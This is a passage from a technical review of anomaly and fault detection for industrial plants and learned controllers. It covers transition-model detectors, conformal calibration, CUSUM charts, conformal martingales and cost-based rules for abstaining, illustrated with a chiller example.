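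The same mistake is easy to make with plant data. If a chiller's load rises through the day and a test fault begins at noon, larger prediction errors in the afternoon can look like detection of the fault even if the rising load caused them. Engineers have no identical plant to run without the fault, but they can compare the afternoon with the same hours on similar fault-free days.

### ACTI-Forward

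The follow-up also introduced a detector called ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) and a simpler version, ACTI-Forward. The simpler version works as follows:

1. On 30 fault-free runs, train a small network f to predict the change in the observation, s′ − s, from s and a.
2. At each step t of operation, compute the residual e = (s′ − s) − f(s, a) and score it by its negative log-likelihood, i(t) = ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e + constant, where Σ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation. Apart from the constant, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the previous section, applied to the residual instead of the reading.
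3. From 20 other fault-free runs, find the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the score at each time step, and compute z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t). Because of the absolute value, unusually small errors count as well as large ones.
4. Average the last 20 values of z.
5. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in 20 further fault-free runs.

In the running example, the residual of 0.5 degrees gives i = 12.5 without the constant. The normal mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so z is about 17. That one step raises the 20-step average from its usual 0.7 to about 1.5, roughly five standard deviations above normal. Smoothing helps less when the plant is steady. With the weakened actuator, the squared residual has an AUROC of 0.52 for a single step and still below 0.6 when averaged over 20 steps.

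In the follow-up's tests, smoothing over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for moderately severe faults, but the alarm came four steps later, or 20 minutes in a plant with five-minute steps. Correcting for the time step added 0.009 to the AUROC, and the alarm came 16 steps earlier. That correction suits a batch reactor, where every batch follows the same recipe. A chiller that runs continuously has no natural step number, so engineers would have to correct for something else, such as the hour of the day or the cooling load.

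The full version of ACTI has a second network that predicts the earlier observation from the later one and the action. The score in step 2 becomes the difference between the forward and backward log-likelihoods. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel this shared difficulty. The idea came from the physics of time reversal, but it brought no demonstrable benefit. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than ACTI-Forward's (95% interval for the difference −0.004 to 0.001), and its alarms came about two steps later. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the correction for the time step may already account for part of the shared difficulty, and they recommend ACTI-Forward.

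### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The follow-up tested the detectors in LunarLander, two other games and three simulated walking or running robots, with ten separately trained policies for each. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds set to catch 95% of faulty steps, ACTI also flagged 13% of normal steps and PEDM flagged 22%. ACTI's advantage was largest for the weakest faults (0.923 against 0.827). ACTI took under two microseconds to score a transition and PEDM took 222, but both are fast enough for a plant that acts every few minutes.

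Much of ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores one transition at a time, may come from smoothing rather than from the model. At moderate severity, smoothing alone added 0.040, about as much as the whole lead. An engineer who already has PEDM could try averaging its scores before replacing it.

The headline figures are also weak evidence about changed dynamics. They cover only the four faults that Mittag and colleagues could scale consistently in all six environments. Three of these (noise, dropout and a sudden shift in the readings) alter the recorded observations but not the simulated system. The fourth is a stuck actuator. The table gives results for some of the harder faults, averaged over five levels of severity.

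| Fault | Game | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled dynamics | LunarLander | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| Scaled dynamics | Acrobot | 0.948 | 0.96 |
| Gradual drift | LunarLander | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| Gradual drift | Breakout | 0.667 | 0.808 |
| Altered under one action | Acrobot | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Altered under one action | Breakout | 0.600 | 0.894 |
| Delayed observations | LunarLander | 0.733 | 0.68 |
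| Delayed observations | Breakout | 0.540 | 0.680 |

ACTI's advantage here comes mainly from Breakout, a simple video game. In the other two games, the detectors score similarly and PEDM is sometimes better. The three robots are missing from these results because none of the faults met the follow-up's conditions for them. In some cases strong versions of a fault made the simulation unstable, and in others the effect did not grow steadily with the setting. The evidence relevant to a fault like a worn pump is therefore a handful of results from three games, most of them well below 0.958.

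Giving the model the action also helped less than expected. In a pilot with one policy and no matched times, including the action appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010, although alarms also came about six steps sooner. The running example suggests why. Its policy always applies u = −x, so a model that predicts the next temperature as 0.4·x, using only the present temperature, has the same residuals as a model that also receives the input. The policies in the tests were nearly as predictable, with at most 5% random actions or a little added noise. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger gain where actions vary more, but they have not tested this. Actions would vary more, for example, in a plant whose operators often override the controller.

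The alarm times also need careful interpretation. With thresholds at the 95th percentile, PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps and ACTI's was 11.1, far shorter than the hundreds of steps in the July benchmark. But both detectors also raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps, which would mean about 14 false alarms a day in a plant that checks every five minutes. Such a threshold also produces some quick detections by chance, since a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first one about 20 steps after a fault, on average.

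### Detection without a transition model

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue in *DEEDEE* that two numbers per sensor can replace a transition model, which takes effort to build. DEEDEE takes the last ten readings of each sensor and computes their mean and a similarity score, s·exp(−d/σ²). Here d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the earlier ones, and s and σ are constants chosen by the user. The mean responds to a shift in the signal's level, and the similarity score to a change in its shape. An isolation forest then scores the pair of numbers for each sensor. It rates a pair as unusual if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest. DEEDEE averages these scores across sensors and ignores the actions. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM.

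DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests on noise that persists from one step to the next. One-step prediction is weak on such noise. But when Aljaafari and colleagues severely changed the dynamics of the Reacher arm, PEDM scored 0.95–0.99 on four of the five changes, while DEEDEE scored 0.65–0.72 on the same four. DEEDEE scored higher only on the change in mass (0.72 against 0.56).

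DEEDEE's scores on the arm also hardly depended on the size of the change. Four of the five were identical for the minor and severe versions, and the fifth was higher for the minor one. A detector responding to the fault should do better when the fault is larger. Aljaafari and colleagues compared scores before and after the onset within the same episode, so DEEDEE may have been detecting the normal progress of the arm's movement. Matched-time tests would settle this, but the follow-up by Mittag and colleagues did not include DEEDEE. For now, adding DEEDEE to a transition model takes little compute, but it is doubtful that it can replace one.

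### Digital twins of a ship and a robot

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a machine and receives its current data. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, built twins of two industrial machines, a ferry and a mobile office robot, but tested both in simulators. Their detector, ODiSAR, forecasts the machine's motion from its recent history. A second part of the network then reconstructs the forecast, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the forecast is unlike those in training. ODiSAR also repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is well above normal, and lists the three variables with the largest errors.

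Because the score doesn't need the next measurement, the warning can come before the forecast period begins. But ODiSAR never compares the forecast with the measurements that follow. If the actuator in the running example weakened while recent temperatures and inputs stayed in their usual range, the twin would make a normal forecast and reconstruct it well. ODiSAR's score is therefore closer to the novelty scores of the previous section than to a residual.

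Isaku and colleagues compared ODiSAR with the plain forecast error, which does use the measurement. For the ferry in wind, waves and currents, the AUROC was 0.975 for ODiSAR and 0.954 for the forecast error. For the robot with noisy position data, both had an AUROC of about 0.965. ODiSAR did much better at the thresholds used in the ferry tests, but the similar AUROCs suggest that a better threshold would greatly improve the forecast error's performance. Neither test changed how the machine itself responds to commands.

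They also tried to collect data from a real robot. Normal operation was easy to record, but adding sensor or actuator faults was difficult and potentially unsafe. They suggest changing the robot's surroundings instead, for example by driving it over sand or oil. Process engineers have the same problem, because few plant managers will let them damage a working valve to test a detector.

### What a guarantee can cover

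*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a transition detector with a stated guarantee. Five autoencoders learn to reconstruct the next observation given the current one. The detector flags a transition only if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold, which Prashant and colleagues choose by ranking the errors from normal runs (a form of conformal calibration). They tested it on four simulated tasks, changing physical properties such as gravity and mass or disturbing the actions. Its average AUROC for these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81, higher than PEDM's on every task.

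According to Prashant and colleagues, the threshold guarantees that the detector will catch a chosen share of abnormal transitions, though they acknowledge that a high share brings many false alarms. The larger problem is that the calibration data contain no abnormal transitions. Ranking normal errors can limit how often normal operation causes an alarm, but the share of abnormal transitions caught depends on what has changed and by how much. In the running example, with the threshold set for exactly 1% false alarms, the detector flags 1.4% of steps near the setpoint after the actuator has lost half its strength. If a standby pump seizes while the others carry the load, the detector flags 1% of steps, the same as before the failure.

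## Setting alarm thresholds and gathering evidence over time

How much operators can trust an alarm depends on both the false alarm rate and how rare faults are. Suppose one step in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal steps and 5% of normal ones. Over 100,000 steps, or nearly a year at five minutes per step, it flags 95 of the 100 abnormal steps and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

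The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right, and a threshold that strict usually misses many more abnormal steps. But faults tend to last, so the 100 abnormal steps are more likely to be one eight-hour fault than 100 separate events. Requiring several unusual scores before raising an alarm can therefore make alarms much more reliable, though it adds some delay.

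### Ranking a score against clean ones

Conformal calibration turns a score into an alarm without assuming any particular distribution:

1. Collect n scores from normal operation, using data that played no part in training the detector.
2. When a new score arrives, count the clean scores that are at least as high. Call this number m and compute p = (m + 1)/(n + 1).
3. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate.

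If the new score is also normal, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1). A promised rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 clean scores, and with fewer the alarm can never sound. (Limiting the error rate among the decisions a system accepts takes a different calculation, which belongs to the next section.)

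With exactly 999 scores, the alarm sounds only when a new score exceeds all of them. Mittag and colleagues used this strictest setting for PEDM, which helps explain its late alarms. The setting is also unreliable, because the 0.1% false alarm rate is guaranteed only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 999 independent scores, the actual rate has about a one in seven chance of being more than double that. With 9,999 scores, the chance is about one in 200.

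### When clean scores stop being comparable

The guarantee requires the clean scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Plant data rarely satisfy this. At five-minute steps, 999 scores cover about three and a half days. If those scores were collected in April, a healthy chiller's scores in July may well exceed all of them.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give a bound for this case. Each clean score i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and

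false alarm rate ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if the new score trades places with score i. If every dᵢ were 0.1, the bound would be about 10%, a hundred times the promised 0.1%. The actual rate could be far lower, but the guarantee would be nearly useless.

The remedy is to give low weights to scores from conditions unlike the current ones. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from recent data, and in their examples the weights reflect periodic patterns. With the forecasting model Chronos, their method flagged 7.7% of normal readings across seven public collections of time series, compared with 11.1% without weights. Both figures come from thresholds chosen with hindsight, and 7.7% would still mean about 22 false alarms a day with a reading every five minutes.

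Engineers can do something similar by hand, for example by comparing a July afternoon only with past periods of similar load and outdoor temperature. But if comparable conditions last only two hours a day, collecting 999 scores takes six weeks.

Successive readings also tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 999 consecutive readings estimate the average about as precisely as 53 independent ones. Autocorrelation also makes false alarms cluster. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrate on whole runs because ordinary conformal guarantees don't cover all the steps of one run jointly. An engineer could do the same for a batch reactor by ranking the highest score of each new batch among the highest scores of past batches. A 1% false alarm rate per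 batch would then require 99 clean batches.

Sinha and colleagues also offer a guarantee of catching failures, something the transition detector at the end of the previous section could not properly support. Their guarantee requires calibration on examples of the failures, which few plants have.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, gathers evidence across steps. Let z(t) be the score at step t, measured in standard deviations from its normal mean. Then

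C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k),

and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k pulls the sum towards zero in normal operation, and the maximum discards old evidence that nothing was wrong. With k = 0.5, scores of 1.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.6 give sums of 0.7, 1.1, 0.3 and 1.4.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that engineers most want to catch. With this setting, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of that size faster in independent Gaussian data. The software company SAS publishes tables of these average times, called run lengths. Its values for a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 are below, in steps.

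| Threshold h | Between false alarms | Delay, 0.5 s.d. shift | Delay, 1 s.d. shift | Delay, 2 s.d. shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 (1.2 days) | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 (3.2 days) | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 (8.9 days) | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but adds only two steps (ten minutes) to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, setting h to 9.7 would reduce false alarms to one a year, with a delay of about 20 steps (an hour and 40 minutes).

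A threshold on single scores is much slower than CUSUM to detect small shifts. If it were set to give false alarms as rarely as CUSUM with h = 5, it would take 52 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. But it is slightly faster than CUSUM for a shift of four standard deviations (1.2 steps against 2.0), and Bourazas notes that engineers often run both.

The run lengths are calculated for independent scores. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 steps gives one every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to chart the residuals of a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones. A transition model can also be used for this if it is accurate enough to leave nearly independent residuals. If it isn't, engineers can set h from the plant's own records. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*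 (2021) takes a similar approach, using a block bootstrap. It joins randomly chosen stretches of normal data, each long enough to preserve the correlation between neighbouring readings, into many artificial histories, then adjusts the limit until false alarms come at the desired rate.

CUSUM also has to add up the right quantity. When the actuator in the running example loses half its strength, the residual r still averages zero near the setpoint, so an ordinary CUSUM of residuals would mostly miss the fault. A more general version adds log(f₁/f₀) at each step, where f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of the new reading with and without the fault. For this fault, the increment is −25ru − 3.125u², which averages −0.037 in normal operation and +0.054 after the fault. With a threshold of 4, detection takes roughly 60 steps, or five hours, and a false alarm occurs about every five or six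 days. This is a big improvement on testing single residuals, which was barely better than guessing, but the engineers have to know which fault they are looking for.

### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales combine the two ideas by accumulating evidence from ranks instead of from scores with a known distribution. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a gambler who starts with 1 and at each step multiplies this wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where p is the conformal p-value and ε is −1, 0 or 1. The method breaks ties in the ranking at random, which makes p uniform between 0 and 1 in normal operation. The multiplier then averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on unusually high scores, and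 the multiplier is 1.5 − p. If a fault pushes every score above the clean ones, wealth grows by nearly half at each step and can pass 100 on the twelfth step, after an hour.

The chance that wealth ever reaches a level c in normal operation is at most 1/c. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same rule with a wider choice of bets. CUSUM guarantees only that false alarms will be far apart on average.

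Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm slows detection more than controlling the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) provides both kinds of control. To limit the chance of any false alarm, it divides one initial stake among all the times at which a change might begin. To control only the average run length, it can give every starting time a full stake, so detecting a late change takes less evidence. Prinster and colleagues tested both kinds on three datasets. Allowing one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average, instead of a 1% chance of ever having one, shortened the detection delay by 12–18%. At five-minute steps, 20,000 observations take 69 days. Most plants can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so controlling the average run length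 will usually be the better choice.

The original martingales add each new score to the reference set, so after a fault begins, faulty scores enter the set and make later ones look less unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by keeping a fixed reference set of clean scores. But reusing the same set makes the p-values dependent. If its scores happen to be slightly low, normal scores will keep ranking too high, and the martingale can grow even when there is no fault. The predictive-rank method adjusts the bets to account for how these ranks behave, which restores the false alarm guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses a fixed reference set, but it describes its false alarm guarantee as nominal and checks it only by experiment.

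Another solution taxes each of the gambler's bets enough to cover the possible error in the clean set. Betting is then profitable only if the average p differs from one half by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of clean scores and δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the tax. For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this is 0.043. If the scores are Gaussian, betting on a lasting shift of less than about 0.15 standard deviations will never be profitable, however long the monitor runs. Detecting smaller shifts requires more clean scores.

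The tax also makes a monitor slower to detect a shift the longer it has been running, because the gambler loses money on bets placed while the plant is healthy. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the median delay of the earlier taxed method rose from 24 steps for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal steps (two weeks in the plant). Their version divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step and holds cash until then. It caught 90% of such late shifts within 72 steps, compared with 245 for the earlier method. On corrupted photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for their version and 245 for the earlier method.

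Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm must become slower to detect shifts as it runs, but the detection delay of their monitor grows only with the logarithm of the time since it started. Their theory assumes independent scores and a sudden shift to a fixed new distribution, so it doesn't cover fouling, although they also tested gradual drift. The monitor's memory use grows with the square of the number of steps, so a plant would probably need to restart it every few months.

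### Alarms for harmful changes only

A hot summer changes a chiller's readings without necessarily making its model wrong. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to avoid raising alarms over such changes. One martingale monitors the inputs alone. When it detects a change, the system gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. A second martingale monitors the prediction errors using those weights. If it raises an alarm and the first martingale has also detected a change, Prinster and colleagues infer that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the second has reacted, they infer that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

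On medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs, an ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. On photographs, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold when the brightening was mild or moderate and raised an alarm when it was severe.

The theory requires that each new observation not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction after finding that their original theorem was false without it. In a plant, a temperature that depends on the previous temperature violates the condition. Feedback also makes the diagnosis less reliable. A weakened actuator makes temperatures vary more, so both martingales may react, and WATCH would then attribute a change in the plant to unfamiliar inputs.

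WATCH needs to know the correct outcome soon after each prediction. For a transition model, the next measurement provides it within minutes, but a policy has no correct action to compare with. The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) also needs these outcomes. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. They argue that ordinary conformal martingales are a poor substitute. If a shift is present from the first observation, the martingale has no earlier normal data to compare with. Even after a period of normal data, only a small fraction of their martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

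Prinster and colleagues got the opposite ranking. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, their martingales took 116–190 observations on average to raise an alarm, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537–803. The two studies used different kinds of shift, so their results don't really contradict each other. But averaging since deployment clearly slows the detection of late faults. If the error rate is 5% for 4,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, the average since the start takes another 2,000 steps, or a week, to reach 10%, before any allowance for statistical uncertainty.

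In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the test to cases where the correct answers are unavailable. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from its inputs. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, and in use they track the share of cases whose predicted error is above it. The second model can be poor, because it only has to rank cases roughly. In tests on four datasets, it explained 10–26% of the variation in errors, yet the method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years, the method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

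The guarantee assumes that cases with a high predicted error but a low true error don't become more common after the shift. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their data. For a controller, the bigger limitation is that the error predictor uses only the inputs, so it might detect that a policy does badly at high loads but can't detect a worn pump when the inputs still look normal.

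### Slow drift and thresholds that learn the fault

A smaller k is better for detecting slow changes. With k = 0.25 and h = 10, the SAS tables give a false alarm every 2,072 steps and a delay of 36.7 steps for a shift of half a standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 6, false alarms are somewhat less frequent, but the delay for the same shift is 51.3 steps. Keeping the reference fixed matters even more than the choice of k, because a reference that keeps moving can adapt to the gradual decline of a fouling heat exchanger, so that no alarm is raised.

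Adaptive thresholds have the same weakness with sudden faults. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects a change and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they consider useful because it reduces the number of alarms. But a fault, such as a stuck valve, may still be present after the method has adapted to it.

Suppose the reference is always the latest 999 scores, the false alarm rate is 1%, and a fault makes every score higher than any normal one. The first ten faulty scores all raise alarms. After that, the chance of an alarm falls, because a new score must rank among the ten highest faulty scores so far. The chance is one half at the twentieth faulty score, 10% at the hundredth, after about eight hours, and back to 1% after three and a half days.

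As a precaution, engineers can keep new scores out of the reference until an inspection or an independent measurement confirms that the plant was healthy. They can let the threshold depend on load and weather but not on recent residuals. They can also run a second detector with a reference frozen at commissioning, and compare the two to see how far the adaptive one has moved. Alarms can stay on until someone acknowledges them, even if the score returns to normal.

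### After retraining

A retrained model produces different scores, so the old clean set no longer applies. The new set has to come from data the new model did not train on, because errors on training data are usually too small and would set the threshold too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, separates alarms from responses such as retraining or recalibration. This is sensible, because automatic retraining could hide the fault that caused the alarm. If a sticking valve caused the alarm, a model retrained on the latest data will predict the sticking valve accurately, and the residuals that revealed the fault will shrink.

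Each restart also brings a new chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly monitors, each with a 5% limit, have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% among them raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 240, which takes at least six more steps to reach with the bets described above.

### Keeping the number of alarms manageable

A plant with many charts can overwhelm its operators with alarms even if each chart is well designed. Fifty independent one-sided charts with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would give a false alarm about every 19 steps, or every hour and a half, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Raising every chart's h to about 8.9 restores an average of three days between false alarms, but increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 steps to 18. Charts that respond to the same fault should also share one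 alarm, so that a single stuck valve doesn't produce a dozen messages.

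## Rules for abstaining from a prediction or an action

An alarm shows that conditions are unusual, but that alone doesn't make abstaining worthwhile. The learned system may still be right, and the fallback has its own drawbacks, such as wasting energy or taking up an inspector's time.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces to a 1970 paper, weighs these costs against each other. A classifier should abstain when

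p × (cost of an error) > cost of the fallback,

where p is the probability that its answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and sending an inspector costs 2. The two sides are equal at p = 2/100, so the classifier should abstain above a 2% error probability. At 1%, answering has an expected cost of 1, which is cheaper than the inspector. At 5%, it has an expected cost of 5.

The cost of an inspection should also include the inspector's mistakes. If the inspector gets 1% of cases wrong, each inspection costs 3 in total and the threshold rises to 3%. The fallback's cost may also depend on the state of the plant, and the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this. If a simpler controller costs 2 on a mild day but 10 on a hot afternoon, when the chillers are near capacity, the learned controller should keep running the plant that afternoon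 unless its error probability exceeds 10%.

A classifier's confidence only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the fallback costs a fifth as much as an error, every confidence above 80% leads to the same decision, so confusing 88% with 96% does no harm. Mistakes close to the threshold are expensive because they can change the decision. If an error costs 100 and a network reports 99% confidence in cases where it is right only 95% of the time, each answer has an expected cost of 5 instead of 1, which is more than the inspector costs.

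### Likely errors and foreign inputs

Out-of-distribution inputs can make a classifier more confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize only faults A and B. For one input, the true probabilities are 60% for A and 40% for B. For another, they are 9% for A, 1% for B and 90% for a fault outside its training. The classifier's probabilities for A and B must add up to one, so even if it gets their ratio right, it reports 60% confidence in A for the first input and 90% for the second. The chance that A is wrong is 40% for the first input and 91% for the second. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that abstaining at low confidence can be arbitrarily bad for this reason.

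They also derive the best rule when both problems can occur. Let r(x) be the probability of an error if the input x is familiar, and let g(x) be the density of x among foreign inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. The classifier should abstain if

r(x) + w·g(x) > λ,

where the weight w and the threshold λ depend on the costs and on how common foreign inputs are. With w = 0, this is Chow's rule. Using the costs above, suppose one input in 1,000 is foreign and every answer to a foreign input is wrong. The rule becomes r(x) + 0.00098·g(x) > 0.02. An answer with r = 0.5% is worth giving unless the reading is more than 15 times as likely under foreign conditions as under familiar ones. At r = 1.5%, a factor of just over five is enough to abstain.

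In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) derive a rule of the same form from a different goal. They aim to accept at least a chosen share of familiar inputs while keeping errors and accepted foreign inputs low. Their rule still requires g, but not the share of foreign inputs, which engineers rarely know. They also prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best joint rule for every kind of foreign data, extending the similar result for detection alone.

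Their remedy is to record unlabelled inputs while the system is in use. They then train a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the familiar data, and derive g from its output. Plants keep such records anyway, but the classifier can learn only about unfamiliar conditions that have already occurred.

Experiments support using both scores. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a test on recordings of brain activity, some artificially altered. Abstaining at low confidence improved accuracy on ordinary recordings, but only an OOD detector protected well against the altered ones. The detector raised accuracy on the full mix of recordings from 67.5% to 80.7%, about the same as on ordinary recordings alone, while accepting 49.5% of cases. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy.

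In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for an OOD score and a confidence score, and accept an input only if it passes both. They measure success by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Using the best OOD score alongside softmax confidence raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the foreign images were very different from the familiar ones, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar.

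These figures use the thresholds that worked best in hindsight, so two scores could not do worse than one. In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds on one kind of foreign image and applied them to another. F1 was 26.0 with two scores and 24.9 with the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the new images would have given 31.9, so setting them for the right kind of foreign input mattered much more than adding the second score.

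### Selectors built on likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat errors and out-of-distribution inputs as one group. They compare p_c(x), the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, with p_w(x), the density of inputs that it gets wrong for any reason. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting a prediction only when p_c(x)/p_w(x) exceeds a threshold lets through the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of correct ones.

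Chow's rule can also be stated in terms of this ratio. If a classifier is right 95% of the time overall, the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1 before considering the input. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds for a particular input. With the costs above, the classifier should answer when its error probability is below 2%, which means odds above 49 to 1. The ratio must therefore be greater than 49/19, or about 2.6.

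The ratio has to be estimated from examples. Heng and Soh's Δ-KNN measures how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours among correctly classified examples and among misclassified ones, then compares the logarithms of the two distances. Their Δ-MDS makes a similar comparison using Mahalanobis distances.

In tests on a large set of photographs and six altered or harder versions of it, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 9.8% with ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 5.9% with Δ-KNN. The gap between the classifier's two highest raw class scores, which takes one subtraction to compute, did slightly better at 5.7%. Combining this gap with Δ-KNN lowered the error rate to 5.0%. On product reviews from a shifted test set, the best combination had an error rate of 13.6%, hardly better than the 13.9% of plain softmax confidence.

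Heng and Soh leave time series to future work. In a plant, engineers could collect examples of wrong predictions from a transition model by counting a prediction as wrong whenever its residual exceeded a chosen size. They could not do the same for a policy because nobody knows the right action. Even with a transition model, errors on a healthy plant may look nothing like errors after a new fault.

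### Thresholds that cap a chosen risk

Engineers who don't trust a classifier's probabilities can treat its confidence as a mere score and test which thresholds are safe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure for this. To keep the selective risk below α with confidence 1 − δ:

1. List candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration data, which are labelled cases that played no part in training.
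2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases that the classifier would accept and the errors among them.
3. Compute p, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α.
4. Starting with the strictest threshold, approve each one that has p ≤ δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Use the loosest approved threshold.

Let α be 2% and δ be 10%. A threshold that accepts 500 calibration cases passes with up to five errors, an observed rate of 1%. This limit depends on testing the thresholds in a fixed order. An engineer who tried 20 thresholds in no particular order would have to divide δ by 20 to allow for lucky results (the Bonferroni correction), and the same threshold would then pass with at most two errors. The list shouldn't start with too strict a threshold, because one that accepts fewer than 114 cases can't pass even with no errors, and if it comes first the procedure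 stops there.

The procedure can also set several thresholds together. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 calibration images to limit two error rates in an image classifier. The classifier could reject at most 5% of familiar images as foreign, and its list of possible labels for an accepted image could omit the true label at most 1% of the time. It also rejected over 99% of images from another collection, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that rate.

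Learn-then-Test assumes that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system meets in use. Consecutive readings from a plant are not independent, so Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes*, mostly calibrate on whole runs. They simulated an electric valve actuator for a rocket engine, with faults such as excess friction or a change in electrical resistance. Their system first rejects out-of-distribution runs, then looks for a fault in the rest, and finally lists the faults that could explain the signals. A second test set had a different mix of faults and more normal operation.

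| Quantity | Target | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar runs rejected as foreign | At most 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Fault reports that were correct | At least 90% | 94% | 93% |
| Faults detected | At least 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Lists that included the true fault | At least 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong entries in the lists | At most 20% | 18% | 18% |

The averages met every target, but detection rates differed widely between faults. The system missed 51% of dry-friction faults in the first test set and 69% in the second, but caught every load-torque fault. Basora and colleagues had also left out two kinds of fault because these looked too much like normal operation. An engineer who needs to catch a particular fault should set a separate target for it.

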